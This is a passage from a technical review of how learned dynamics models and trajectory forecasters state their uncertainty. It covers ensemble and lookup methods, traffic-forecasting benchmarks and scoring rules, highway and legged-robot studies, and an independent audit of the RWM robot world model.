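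Keeping the network fixed preserves only the errors on which the networks disagree. Adding networks helps only up to a point. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) tested up to 15 networks on a chaotic system and found that the spread from trajectory sampling stopped growing after four.

### Generating the leftover error

PETS also draws the aleatoric noise independently at every step, always from a bell curve. Independent draws can fail in the same way as redrawing the network. For example, a drone may carry a payload that none of its sensors can weigh. The payload's weight is random as far as the model is concerned, but it stays the same for the whole flight.

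In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) first trained an ensemble of recurrent models to forecast whole trajectories from a starting state and a series of actions. For each training example, they then picked one ensemble member at random and subtracted its forecast from the actual trajectory. They trained another recurrent network, a conditional variational autoencoder, to generate these errors. This is a generative model, which turns random numbers into samples resembling its training data. Each forecast adds one generated error to one member's trajectory, and repeating this many times gives the spread of possible trajectories.

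The subtraction prevents double counting. When data are scarce, a generative model trained directly on the trajectories tends to include uncertainty caused by the lack of data in the randomness it predicts. Adding ensemble disagreement then counts that uncertainty twice and makes the forecast too wide.

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. One was an arm that pushes a ball, with random disturbances to its motors, over 120 steps. The other was a drone with a hidden payload that varied between flights, over 60 steps. In 250 scenarios for each robot, the model predicted the probability that the robot would finish its task in time. The table gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better.

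| Test | Ensemble plus generated errors | Generative model alone | Step-by-step bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, ample data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Arm, scarce data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, scarce data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. The new method does far better than that for the arm, but barely better for the drone with scarce data. The step-by-step bell curves, which work much like a single PETS network, did so badly on the drone that their forecasts must often have been confident and wrong. The hidden payload is a likely reason, since drawing new noise at every step treats the payload as if it changed many times a second.

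The separation between the two kinds of uncertainty is imperfect. The residual left after subtracting one member's forecast includes any error that all the members share, which the generative model treats as randomness. This does little harm in familiar conditions, because the intervals still have about the right width. But the generated errors are based on the training data, so in unfamiliar conditions they may be far too small, and a planner that uses only the "epistemic" part will miss the shared error completely.

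### Looking up past errors

*HopCast* uses a single network to produce one best-guess forecast, without passing uncertainty from step to step. A second component looks up the errors of similar past predictions.

HopCast estimates the forecast error from the starting state, the current forecast state and the number of steps so far. The current state alone is a poor guide to the error, because a rollout may have reached the same state after 10 steps or after 300. HopCast compares this combination with 2,000 earlier ones in its memory, turns the similarities into probabilities, and draws 1,000 stored errors with those probabilities. The average of the drawn errors corrects the forecast, and their 5th and 95th percentiles give the 90% interval.

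The intervals can therefore narrow again later in the rollout. In one example they narrowed around step 270, where the forecast was close to the truth, while the intervals from trajectory sampling stayed wide because of uncertainty that had built up earlier.

Shahid and Fleming compared HopCast with three ways of running an ensemble of networks forward. In trajectory sampling, each particle kept the same network throughout the forecast. In the second method, each network passed only its mean prediction to the next step. Moment matching pooled all the particles at every step, fitted a bell curve to them and drew new particles from it.

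The tests used five commonly studied systems of equations: Lotka–Volterra (predators and prey), Lorenz (a chaotic model of air currents), FitzHugh–Nagumo (a nerve cell), Lorenz95 (a chaotic system with five variables) and a glycolytic oscillator (sugar breakdown in a cell). Each was run at three noise levels. The calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between stated and actual coverage for nine intervals, from 10% to 90%. The table gives this error, then the average interval width, both averaged over the noise levels.

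| System and horizon | HopCast | Trajectory sampling | Means only | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra, 300 steps | 0.011; 2.7 | 0.177; 5.8 | 0.232; 2.3 | 0.343; 1.5 |
| Lorenz, 300 steps | 0.016; 36.0 | 0.085; 44.2 | 0.131; 30.6 | 1.007; 12.1 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo, 400 steps | 0.174; 0.83 | 0.055; 1.38 | 0.271; 0.97 | 0.813; 0.73 |
| Lorenz95, 300 steps | 0.004; 5.4 | 0.012; 5.6 | 0.177; 3.7 | 0.325; 3.7 |
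| Glycolytic oscillator, 400 steps | 0.026; 0.27 | 0.048; 0.41 | 0.263; 0.23 | 0.960; 0.12 |
| All five | 0.046; 9.03 | 0.075; 11.48 | 0.21; 7.56 | 0.68; 3.63 |

The overall calibration errors mean that coverage is typically off by about 7 percentage points for HopCast, 9 for trajectory sampling, 15 for means only and 27 for moment matching. The overall widths are less informative because they mix different units and mostly reflect the Lorenz system.

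Moment matching had the worst calibration in every system, and its intervals were the narrowest or tied for narrowest. This would be expected if it loses persistent errors. Drawing new particles from a pooled curve breaks the link between a particle's position and the network that moved it there, much as switching networks does. Consistent with this, moment matching was best calibrated in all five systems at the highest noise level, where persistent errors make up a smaller part of the total. For Lorenz95, its calibration error fell from 0.62 at the lowest noise level to 0.0036 at the highest.

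The evidence that HopCast beats trajectory sampling is weaker. HopCast had the lowest calibration error in only 7 of the 15 settings, and trajectory sampling beat it at every noise level of the nerve-cell system. HopCast's forecasts had the lowest squared error in 11 settings. Shahid and Fleming's claim that it outperforms the other methods in the vast majority of cases therefore fits the squared errors better than the calibration errors.

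The test may also have favored HopCast. Shahid and Fleming added measurement noise after solving the equations, so the noise doesn't affect how the true system moves. A network trained on such data can learn this noise as if it were real randomness in the motion. Trajectory sampling would then add it again at every step and make the intervals too wide.

The other concern is the data split. The paper describes breaking all the trajectories into single steps, shuffling the steps and only then setting aside 20% for testing. HopCast could therefore look up errors from the same trajectories it was tested on. For Lotka–Volterra, 2,000 stored errors from 500 trajectories would average about four per trajectory. In use, a car entering a junction has no stored errors from later in the same maneuver.

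Shahid and Fleming also replaced the ensemble in the PETS planner with HopCast. The table gives the rewards on four simulated tasks, where higher is better. They took the ensemble scores from Chua and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | HopCast | Trajectory sampling | Means only | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 181 | 183 | 180 | 181 |
| Pushing with an arm | −45 | −46 | −48 | −46 |
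| Reaching with an arm | −44 | −43 | −44 | −45 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,170 | 7,100 | 5,700 | 200 |

HopCast and trajectory sampling earn nearly the same reward. Moment matching also does well on the three easier tasks, so a planner can earn a good reward with intervals that might be badly calibrated. On the half-cheetah, moment matching fails almost completely. Ensembles whose networks don't output a variance scored worse, at about −95 on both arm tasks and no more than 3,950 on the half-cheetah.

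HopCast assumes that similar situations lead to similar errors. The width of its intervals depends on how broadly it searches for similar cases, a setting that Shahid and Fleming tuned by hand for each output, with values from 15 to 2,200. In their examples, 10 made the intervals too narrow and 1,000 made them too wide. The intervals are valid only up to the longest horizon in the training data, and only for the same time between steps. Because HopCast always converts similarities into probabilities that add up to one, it returns a full set of errors even when nothing in memory resembles the current situation. For an object like the pickup under tow in Phoenix, it could give a narrow interval based on ordinary pickups.

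### Forecasting without feedback

Another option is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. In *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020) trained a network that takes the current state, a future time and the settings of the robot's controller, and outputs the state at that time. Predicting the state 200 steps ahead takes one evaluation, the same as predicting it 2 steps ahead.

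With this approach, any two moments of a recording form a training example, so a recording of 500 steps provides about 125,000 examples. In tests on a cart and pole, a robot arm and a small quadrotor, the direct model was less accurate than step-by-step models for the first 25 steps or so. Beyond about 50 steps it was more accurate, with up to ten times less squared error. The result for the real quadrotor is weaker evidence than the simulation results, because Lambert and colleagues had to test on the same 16 flights they had trained on.

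The direct model's stated uncertainty can also shrink later in the forecast, for instance when an arm settles at its target, whereas a step-by-step model's usually keeps growing. Lambert and colleagues illustrated this with a single reaching motion and gave no coverage figures. If the direct model predicts the wrong resting position, its late intervals will be too narrow, and no earlier growth in uncertainty will have warned of the error.

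The direct model assumes that the controller's settings stay fixed for the whole forecast, so it can't represent a planner that replans partway through. When both kinds of model planned the cart's movements only once, at the start, the direct model did better, but a step-by-step model that replanned after every step did best. The method suits a robot's own motion better than traffic, because another driver has no controller settings to feed in. It also treats each future time separately, so it can show how uncertain a position is at 2 s and at 4 s, but not whether a vehicle that is ahead of its forecast at 2 s will still be ahead at 4 s.

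Diffusion models generate the whole path at once, which keeps the positions at different times consistent with each other. They start from random noise and remove it in stages until a plausible path remains. Different starting noise gives different paths, so a planner can measure the uncertainty by generating many paths, but each path requires running every stage.

Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, estimate the spread from a single path. To remove noise, a diffusion model learns the *score*, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, which shows how to change a path slightly to make it more plausible. The faster this slope changes around a path, the narrower the peak in probability. For a bell curve, the rate of change is one divided by the variance, so a rate of 4 per square meter means a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

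Computing these rates for every step of a path is too slow for a moving robot. The method, called SCOPE, therefore trains a small extra network in advance to output them, including how errors at different steps are correlated. In pedestrian tests, the diffusion model produced six possible paths with a probability for each, and SCOPE put a bell-curve region, or tube, around each path. Finally, Xue and colleagues multiplied the variance at each step by a separate factor fitted on held-out data. These factors can grow with the horizon, unlike a single constant, but they are the same in every situation.

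A forecast takes 12.9 ms, including less than 1 ms for the tubes. Generating enough paths to measure the spread took up to seven times as long. With 12 simulated pedestrians in a forked corridor, SCOPE had a log score of −60.6, compared with −43.6 for a method that generated 256 paths. A robot crossing the corridor succeeded in 92% of attempts with SCOPE, 88% with SCOPE without its final correction, 87% with the 256 paths, 85% with a forecast that assumed constant speed, and 65% with no forecast.

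Speed mattered most in a test with a real robot arm working beside a person. The arm hit the person in 10% of trials with SCOPE, 27% with 64 generated paths and 33% with 128. Generating 128 paths should have given a better estimate of the spread, but the forecasts arrived too late. Each method had only 30 trials, so the difference between 3 collisions with SCOPE and 8 with 64 paths could be due to chance.

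SCOPE relies on each tube having a single peak that looks like a bell curve near its top. Xue and colleagues checked this in the corridor with three pedestrians and found a single peak for about 93% of the probability. Rare behavior far from the peak has little effect on the curvature at the peak, so a tube can be too narrow for a pedestrian who suddenly turns around.

The pedestrian forecasts were also only 12 steps long, so these results are weak evidence about 80-step forecasts. SCOPE computes a tube around the forecast path in 12.9 ms, but it estimates only aleatoric uncertainty and assumes the diffusion model's density is correct. If that model was trained on people walking in one corridor and is then used on a crowd that moves differently, its density may have a sharp peak in the wrong place. SCOPE would then put a narrow tube around the wrong path.

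## Forecasting what other vehicles will do

Much of the uncertainty in forecasting other vehicles comes from decisions their drivers have not yet made. A traffic forecaster takes in the recent positions, speeds and headings of everything moving nearby, and a map of the lanes. For each vehicle, it outputs a small set of possible trajectories, usually six, each with a probability or confidence score. Each trajectory represents one mode, such as "pulls out" or "stays put".

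The field relies mainly on two public benchmarks. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction* task, models receive 1 s of tracks and predict the positions of up to eight road users over the next 8 s. In Argoverse 2, a dataset of about 250,000 urban scenarios from six US cities, models receive 5 s of tracks and predict the next 6 s.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Early learned forecasters were recurrent networks. Social LSTM (2016) ran one network per person and pooled the internal states of neighbors' networks, so each forecast accounted for the people nearby. Trajectron++ (2020) added a random input, so the same history could produce several predicted futures. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Mode-as-Sequence* that such networks often suffer from compounding error over long horizons.

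Transformers largely replaced them. A transformer is a network that computes how strongly each element of its input, here each vehicle and lane segment, should influence every other. Well-known examples such as MTR and Wayformer (both 2022) predict the whole path at once. Step-by-step forecasting has since returned, now using transformers. A model called DONUT predicts a short segment of path, moves its reference point to the end of that segment, and uses the segment as input for the next prediction. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) feeds back a latent code instead of the segment. Each of its alternative forecasts is a single deterministic rollout, so the model expresses uncertainty only through the differences between the alternatives and the probabilities assigned to them.

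DONUT-NLL, a version of DONUT, has the best published score on Waymo's benchmark. In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) reported that their model scored 0.502 on Soft mAP, Waymo's main measure, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier result in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues was 0.497, from a version of MTR that combined several models and also used lidar. On Argoverse 2, the original DONUT scored 1.79 and DeMo scored 1.84 in Xu and colleagues' comparison of single models, where lower is better. MoCAR scored about the same as DONUT.

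Organized competition has slowed. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal contests for 2026, though the leaderboards stay open. *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (2026) reports that the Argoverse 2 leaderboard no longer accepts submissions. The dataset's creators have also released the test answers, which *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) used for its scoring. The reliability of new Argoverse 2 results therefore depends on researchers not tuning their models on the test set.

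### Scores that ignore the stated probabilities

The most common accuracy score is *minADE*, the minimum average displacement error. It is the smallest average distance between any forecast trajectory and the true path. A related score, *minFDE*, is the smallest distance between any forecast's final position and the true final position. Neither score uses the probabilities assigned to the forecasts.

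Suppose that a car is waiting at a driveway, and that cars in this situation pull out 70% of the time. Two forecasters draw the same two trajectories, one for pulling out and one for staying put. One gives pulling out a probability of 70%, and the other gives it 95%. Their minADE is the same whatever the car does, because the closest trajectory is the same. The log loss, which is the log score for a choice between distinct outcomes, does separate them:

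- at 70%: 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61
- at 95%: 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.00 = 0.93

The overconfident forecaster assigns a 1 in 20 chance to the car staying put, when the actual chance is nearly 1 in 3. Zoox blamed this kind of error for its Las Vegas collision, and minADE would not have revealed the error.

Soft mAP uses only the order of the confidence scores. It sorts the forecasts for all road users by confidence and is higher when trajectories that ended near the truth rank above those that missed. Waymo states that only the relative ranking counts and that the scores need not add up to 1. A model could therefore exaggerate its confidences without lowering its soft mAP, as long as their order stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues argue that ranking is sufficient for planning. This is true for a planner that prepares only for the most likely future, but one that weighs a collision against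 an unnecessary slowdown needs the actual probabilities.

Argoverse 2's main score, Brier-minFDE, comes closer to testing probabilities. It adds (1 − p)² to the final distance error in meters, where p is the probability given to the trajectory that ended closest to the truth. In the driveway example, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a 70% forecast and 0.27 for a 95% forecast. The overconfident forecaster could offset this difference by placing its endpoints 6 cm closer to the truth.

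With three or more possible outcomes, Brier-minFDE rewards some overconfidence. If the true probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, forecasting them exactly gives an expected penalty of 0.400, while forecasting 61%, 36% and 3% lowers it to 0.387. *Pivot-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (2026) worsens the problem by defining p as the highest forecast probability. A model could then remove the penalty by always assigning 100% to one outcome.

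The usual training method, *winner-take-all*, also distorts probabilities. Each recorded example adjusts only the predicted trajectory closest to it. This keeps the trajectories from all becoming the same, but it produces many nearly identical trajectories for common maneuvers. If driving straight has a 60% chance and the model divides that among 30 similar trajectories, each gets about 2%, so a single trajectory for a rare turn with a 5% chance ranks higher.

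In *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models predict 64 trajectories, then compared two ways of reducing them to five. For Wayformer on the nuScenes dataset, keeping the five most probable trajectories gave a minFDE of 8.3 m, while merging similar trajectories into five groups gave 3.1 m. Both methods started from the same 64 trajectories, so the stated probabilities were a poor guide to which ones to keep.

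Wu and colleagues then retrained only the probabilities, sharing the credit for each example among neighboring trajectories. Wayformer's average log score for its top five trajectories improved from 4,405 to 1,796. A trajectory probability of 1 in 1,000 adds only 6.9 to this score, so nearly all of the remaining 1,796 must come from true paths far outside the predicted spread around the chosen trajectories. On Waymo's data, the same retraining reduced minFDE by only 5 to 10%, and Wayformer missed the true endpoint more often than before.

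Knoche and colleagues trained DONUT-NLL on the log score of its whole forecast. They then selected a separate set of six trajectories for each benchmark score, without changing the model. The set selected for Soft mAP scored 0.502 on that measure, with a minFDE of 1.33 m. The set selected for distance had a minFDE of 1.03 m but a Soft mAP of only 0.165. A leaderboard position therefore depends heavily on which six trajectories the researchers submit.

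This selection method is also an indirect test of the model's probabilities, because it picks the trajectories that would score best if the model's forecast were correct. It improved minFDE from 1.22 m to 1.02 m for the model trained on the log score, but slightly worsened it, from 1.05 m to 1.08 m, for the winner-take-all version. The log-score model's forecast was evidently closer to what drivers did.

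### Highway traffic: the X-TRACK study

Chugh and Dorn (October 2026) directly tested stated uncertainty on highway traffic in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*. They extended X-TRACK, a model that forecasts one vehicle's motion from its own past motion and that of up to eight neighbors, without a map. A recurrent network encodes each vehicle's history, a second network weighs the neighbors' influence, and another recurrent network predicts the target vehicle's motion step by step.

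*X-TRACK* (Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn, 2025) predicts how hard a vehicle will accelerate or brake and how fast it will turn, then uses standard equations of motion to convert these values into speed, heading and position. It limits acceleration and braking to 9 m/s² and turning to 71.26 degrees a second. Its average error over 5 s was 0.56 m, compared with 1.14 m for a related model that predicts positions directly.

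The equations probably contribute more to this improvement than the limits do, because they rule out sideways jumps and sudden changes of speed in every forecast. The turning limit still allows paths that no car could follow. At 30 m/s, a typical highway speed, turning at the limit of 71 degrees a second would take a sideways acceleration of 3.8 g, several times what tires can provide.

The data come from highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German highways. The model takes 3 s of motion as input and forecasts 5 s, or 125 steps at the recording rate of 25 frames a second. Chugh and Dorn trained it on 9,604 scenarios and tested it on 2,747.

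Chugh and Dorn compared two ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty. The first, *Monte Carlo dropout*, uses a single trained network. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this during forecasting, so every run uses a slightly different network. They ran it 20 times per forecast. In the network's recurrent parts, they kept the same units switched off throughout each run, so that the run's errors persisted from step to step. The second was a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks with small differences in design.

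Each dropout run or ensemble network also outputs a mean and a variance for acceleration and turning rate at every step. Chugh and Dorn drew 16 sequences from each of these forecasts and passed them through the equations of motion, which gave 320 trajectories with dropout and 80 with the ensemble. The total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric part, which is the average spread within a run or network, and an epistemic part, which is the spread between the mean trajectories of different runs or networks.

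Both parts of the uncertainty grew with the horizon, and they grew faster with dropout than with the ensemble. The aleatoric part was a substantial share of the total for both methods. The total rose by several orders of magnitude over the 5 s. No single power law, in which uncertainty grows in proportion to time raised to a fixed exponent, fits this rise, because the exponent changed over time and growth was stronger at longer horizons.

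An acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² that lasts for a full 5 s forecast shifts the predicted position by 1.25 m, and the shift grows with the square of time. If the error instead changes randomly at each of the forecast's 125 time steps, the typical shift is only 0.13 m and grows with time to the power 1.5. Real errors are a mixture of the two. A driver who is keeping a steady speed now may also brake or change lanes three seconds later.

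The ensemble's actual errors show a similar pattern. Its root-mean-square error was 0.04 m at 1 s, 0.16 m at 2 s, 0.51 m at 3 s, 1.09 m at 4 s and 1.87 m at 5 s. Between 1 and 2 s, the error grew roughly with the square of time. If it had kept growing that way, it would have been 1.0 m at 5 s, little more than half the actual error.

Chugh and Dorn drew the accelerations independently at every step, which on its own would make the spread of positions too narrow. Their training partly corrects for this by also comparing that spread with the recorded paths, so the network can learn to overstate the randomness of each step to get the spread about right.

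| Measure | X-TRACK | With dropout | With ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over 5 s | 0.56 m | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
| Average error at 5 s | 1.76 m | 1.79 m | 1.49 m |
| Mean stated variance | – | 1.32 m² | 0.75 m² |
| Log score (lower is better) | – | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Average gap between stated and actual coverage | – | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of uncertainty with error | – | 0.34 | 0.33 |

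The ensemble was clearly more accurate, yet its log score was slightly worse, probably because its narrower spread sometimes understated the uncertainty. For both methods, the stated uncertainty only weakly predicted which forecasts would go wrong. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in error.

A rival diffusion model called cVMDx had a smaller coverage gap (0.10) than either version of X-TRACK in the table, so choosing a forecaster by coverage gap alone would have selected it. But it was the worst of the three overall, with an average error of 3.80 m at 5 s, a log score of 11.32, and almost no correlation between its uncertainty and its error (0.05).

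It is unclear whether X-TRACK's raw uncertainty was too small or too large. In one of the study's tables, the 95% regions contained only 67% of outcomes with dropout and 62% with the ensemble, which would be severe overconfidence. The text contradicts this, describing coverage as higher than stated at most levels and about right near 95%. The table's figures are doubtful. In a related test using only ensemble disagreement, Chugh and Dorn reported 42.4% coverage for the 95% regions and an average gap of 0.08 between stated and actual coverage over 19 levels. Those two figures are incompatible, because if the 95% regions held only 42.4% of outcomes, the smaller regions could not have held more, and the average gap would have been at least 0.16.

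Correcting both methods with conformal prediction brought their coverage to between 95% and 96%, measured at individual times rather than over whole paths. The prediction regions averaged 2.6 m across with dropout and 2.1 m with the ensemble.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary traffic. Most highway driving is staying in lane, but the researchers balanced the scenarios so that lane changes were well represented. Because the coverage figures pool both maneuvers, the regions may be too wide for cars staying in lane and too narrow for cars changing lanes. Each region is also a single ellipse, so, like the bell curve in moment matching, it can't show staying in lane and changing lanes as two separate futures.

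### Vehicles that react to one another

X-TRACK forecasts one vehicle at a time, as does Waymo's main benchmark task. Suppose two cars reach a merge together and exactly one always yields, with each equally likely to do so. A forecaster that gives each car a 50% chance of going first is perfectly calibrated for both. But a planner that treats the two forecasts as independent will assign a 25% chance to both cars going and a 25% chance to both waiting, although neither ever happens.

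A *joint forecast* assigns probabilities to combinations of trajectories instead. With six trajectories per vehicle, two vehicles have 36 combinations and eight have almost 1.7 million, so joint models predict a few complete scenes directly. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* task asks for up to six joint futures of two interacting road users over 8 s. It computes minADE by averaging both road users' errors within the same joint future, so a model can't combine the best path for each from different futures. A forecast also counts as a miss unless at least one joint future is close for both.

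Zhou and colleagues won the 2025 contest on joint forecasting with a miss rate of 38%. DONUT-NLL's miss rate for single road users is 9%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks use different scenes, but joint forecasting is clearly far from solved. Training is also difficult. In examples from *IMR* (2026), a model trained on each vehicle separately produced varied but less accurate paths. When trained on whole scenes, it produced futures so alike that none matched what happened.

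Even a joint forecast of the other vehicles can leave out the effect of the forecasting car's own actions. At the driveway, suppose the waiting car pulls out 90% of the time when the approaching driver slows down and 40% of the time when the driver keeps going. If 60% of the recorded drivers slowed down, the car pulled out in 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70% of the recordings. A forecast of 70% is calibrated on those recordings but wrong whether the self-driving car slows down or keeps going. If it keeps its speed because it expects the other car to pull out and clear the lane, the other car will stay put 60% of the time.

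The planner needs a separate forecast for each action it is considering. Recorded traffic is an imperfect source for these forecasts because each recording shows the result of only one action. Drivers also slow down in response to what they see, such as the waiting car already creeping forward. Some of the difference between 90% and 40% may therefore reflect what the approaching driver saw, in which case slowing down would influence the other car less than it appears to in the recordings.

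Many simulations don't settle this question either. In the closed-loop test in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), the planner controls its own car step by step, but every other vehicle follows its recorded path. If the planner's car brakes for the vehicle at the driveway, that vehicle still moves exactly as it did in the recording.

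## A legged robot trained inside a learned simulator

A dynamics model of a robot's body can forecast the results of commands the robot never received. If those forecasts are good enough, the model can replace the physics simulator in which a walking robot's controller usually learns by trial and error. *Robotic World Model*, by three researchers at ETH Zurich, describes a learned simulator of this kind, RWM, for the four-legged robot ANYmal D.

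RWM is a gated recurrent network, which learns how much of its memory to replace at each step. It takes in the last 32 states and commands, or 0.64 s of motion, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 45 numbers in the next state. It also predicts which feet and knees touch the ground and whether the robot falls. During training it forecasts 8 steps at a time from its own predictions, and the loss includes the error at every step. This trains the network on slightly wrong inputs like those in a long rollout. The usual alternative, one-step training or *teacher forcing*, always supplies the true previous state.

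Once trained, RWM simulates 4,096 imagined robots at a time for 100 steps, or 2 s. The controller chooses their commands, and a standard reinforcement learning method adjusts it to earn more reward, mainly for matching a requested walking speed and turning rate. On the real robot, the finished controller scored 0.90 for following these requests, the same as a controller trained for 250 million steps in a physics simulator. RWM was trained on 6 million steps, about 33 hours of motion, which also came from a physics simulator, so the method still needed a simulator but for fewer steps.

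A controller trained inside a model can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Early in training, RWM predicted higher rewards than the same behavior earned in the physics simulator. The controller failed more than 20 times on average while the ETH researchers were still updating RWM with new data from a single simulated robot. On hardware, such failures could damage the robot.

### Charging the controller for disagreement

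Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, therefore trained controllers from recorded data alone, with no further trials until deployment. Their model, RWM-U, has five output heads on one shared recurrent network. Each head predicts the next state, and the spread between the five predictions is the ensemble disagreement. At every imagined step the controller receives

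reward = task reward − λ × disagreement,

where the weight λ sets how much reward one unit of disagreement costs. Imagined motion in poorly known states then pays less, so the controller has a reason to avoid them.

The choice of λ strongly affected how the real robots, ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1, moved. With λ at 0.2, the controllers earned high imagined rewards but produced unstable gaits and frequent collisions. With λ at 2.0, the robots stood still or made small, useless movements. They walked well with λ at 1.0. Li and colleagues showed these differences in pictures and videos but gave no scores.

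They did score ANYmal D controllers trained on different mixtures of simulated and real data.

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The controller that collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88. The best mixture beat both, though its lead over the second was small.

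Li and colleagues attribute the decline with more real data to a lack of variety, because real recordings contain few falls or other risky moments. They report in their appendix that they collected about 200,000 real steps in total, roughly an hour of walking, but they don't explain where the other real steps in the last two rows came from. If those rows repeat the same hour, the model also learned from fewer distinct situations, which may be a second reason for the decline.

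None of the four scores is for a controller trained without the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed. The evidence for its contribution comes from simulation, where controllers trained without it collided and fell.

### An exact rebuild and rules fixed in advance

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* and a second audit, both from November 2026, tested RWM's forecasts and RWM-U's uncertainty. Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, wrote both, so they are independent of ETH Zurich but not of each other. The second audit also runs other checks on the model and trains controllers inside it.

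Singh first rebuilt the model from the papers and the public code. Before any training, the rebuild gave the same outputs as the original, bit for bit, and the same gradients across all 7 loss terms and 106 blocks of parameters. Later differences therefore came from the training method or the data, not from a faulty copy. Running the original model through separate code also revealed that ETH's public evaluation program supplied each joint command one step late, which raised the measured one-step error by 55%.

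The public data are 10,000 rows (200 s) of simulated walking on flat ground at a single trotting gait, or 0.13% of the data ETH reports using. Singh found that the file joins ten separate 20-second episodes without marking where they begin, and split it back into those episodes. To test the training method, Singh trained models on eight episodes and tested them on the other two, repeating this until each episode had been used for testing once.

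Each episode contains two non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps (32 of history and 368 of forecast), so the ten episodes provide 20. An earlier analysis counted 3,200 overlapping trajectories that came from only four independent ones, and Singh withdrew the result that relied on them.

Singh also registered decision rules before running the tests. Each rule specified the measure, the threshold and the possible verdicts, including "not settled". The first audit had 35 rules, but one entered the project's records 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, so Singh stopped counting it as registered. The evidence for the dates of the later rules is Singh's own records, which is weaker evidence than registration with an outside body.

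### Better at one step, worse at 368

In the main test, 368 steps (7.4 s) ahead, models trained on rollouts had lower error than teacher-forced models on all ten held-out episodes. The teacher-forced error was 5.9 times as large overall. One step ahead, the teacher-forced models had slightly lower error, but they did better on only 6 of the 10 episodes, so this result is less certain.

Singh traced the difference to how much the models amplify or shrink their own errors. The growth rate measures how fast the gap between two copies of a model widens or closes when they start from almost identical internal states and receive the same commands. It is an average counterpart of the stretch factor L in the error bound.

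| Steps forecast in each training example | Growth rate per second | Small gap after 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.61 | 3.4 times as large |
| 2 | +0.44 | 2.4 times as large |
| 8 | −0.43 | 0.42 times as large |
| 16 | −1.13 | 0.10 times as large |
| 32 | −1.38 | 0.06 times as large |

A model trained on its own rollouts can learn to damp errors because its training includes them. But a model that damps errors can still settle smoothly on the wrong motion. The original ETH model, by contrast, amplifies small gaps at a rate of 0.70 per second but still forecasts well, perhaps because it learned from about 750 times as much data.

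After 2 s, in which the robot traveled 1.5 m, the rollout-trained models misplaced it by 0.51 m and the teacher-forced models by 0.84 m. Assuming that the robot would keep its last measured velocity was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.45 m. By 7.4 s, the rollout-trained models had become more accurate than this constant-velocity forecast. They had only eight episodes to learn from, so these errors are weak evidence of what RWM can do with its full training data.

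One-step tests also missed damage from making the model smaller. Engineers often delete a network's smallest weights so that it runs faster on a robot's computer. After Singh deleted 30% of the weights this way, the model's one-step forecasts kept 90% of their advantage over assuming no change, but its forecasts at 2 s kept only 39%. By 7.4 s, the model was worse than assuming no change. Brief further training restored the lost accuracy.

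### Good ranking, wrong size

Over forecasts of up to 100 steps, the original ETH model's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its actual error. Part of that correlation arises because both tend to grow along any rollout, so the step count alone would also rank errors fairly well. Disagreement ranked them better than the step count at every horizon from 8 steps on. When Singh compared only forecasts at the same step and allowed for some trajectories being harder than others, the correlation was 0.42, which is a fairer measure of what the five heads add.

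The stated size of the errors was far too small, and the shortfall grew with the horizon.

| Forecast length | Outcomes within one stated standard deviation | Factor needed to reach 68% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 steps | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 steps | 3.6% | 42 |

Each row pools all steps up to that length. No public file lists the ETH model's training data, so the model may have been trained on these ten episodes, which could make the figures too favorable. In Singh's own ensembles, the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps was about a third lower on training episodes than on held-out ones.

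*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* separates three causes. One is that disagreement among the five heads misses any error they all share. This problem is already present at the first step, when the model still receives the true state and no error has accumulated. The squared error at that step was 174 times what the disagreement implied.

The heads also have too much in common. They read the same recurrent memory, and 89% of the parameters behind each head's prediction are shared by all five. Singh instead trained five complete networks separately and used them as an ensemble. Their predicted uncertainty at 100 steps was about twice as close to the right size, though still much too small. Part of this improvement may have come from the ensemble having 3.5 times as many parameters in total.

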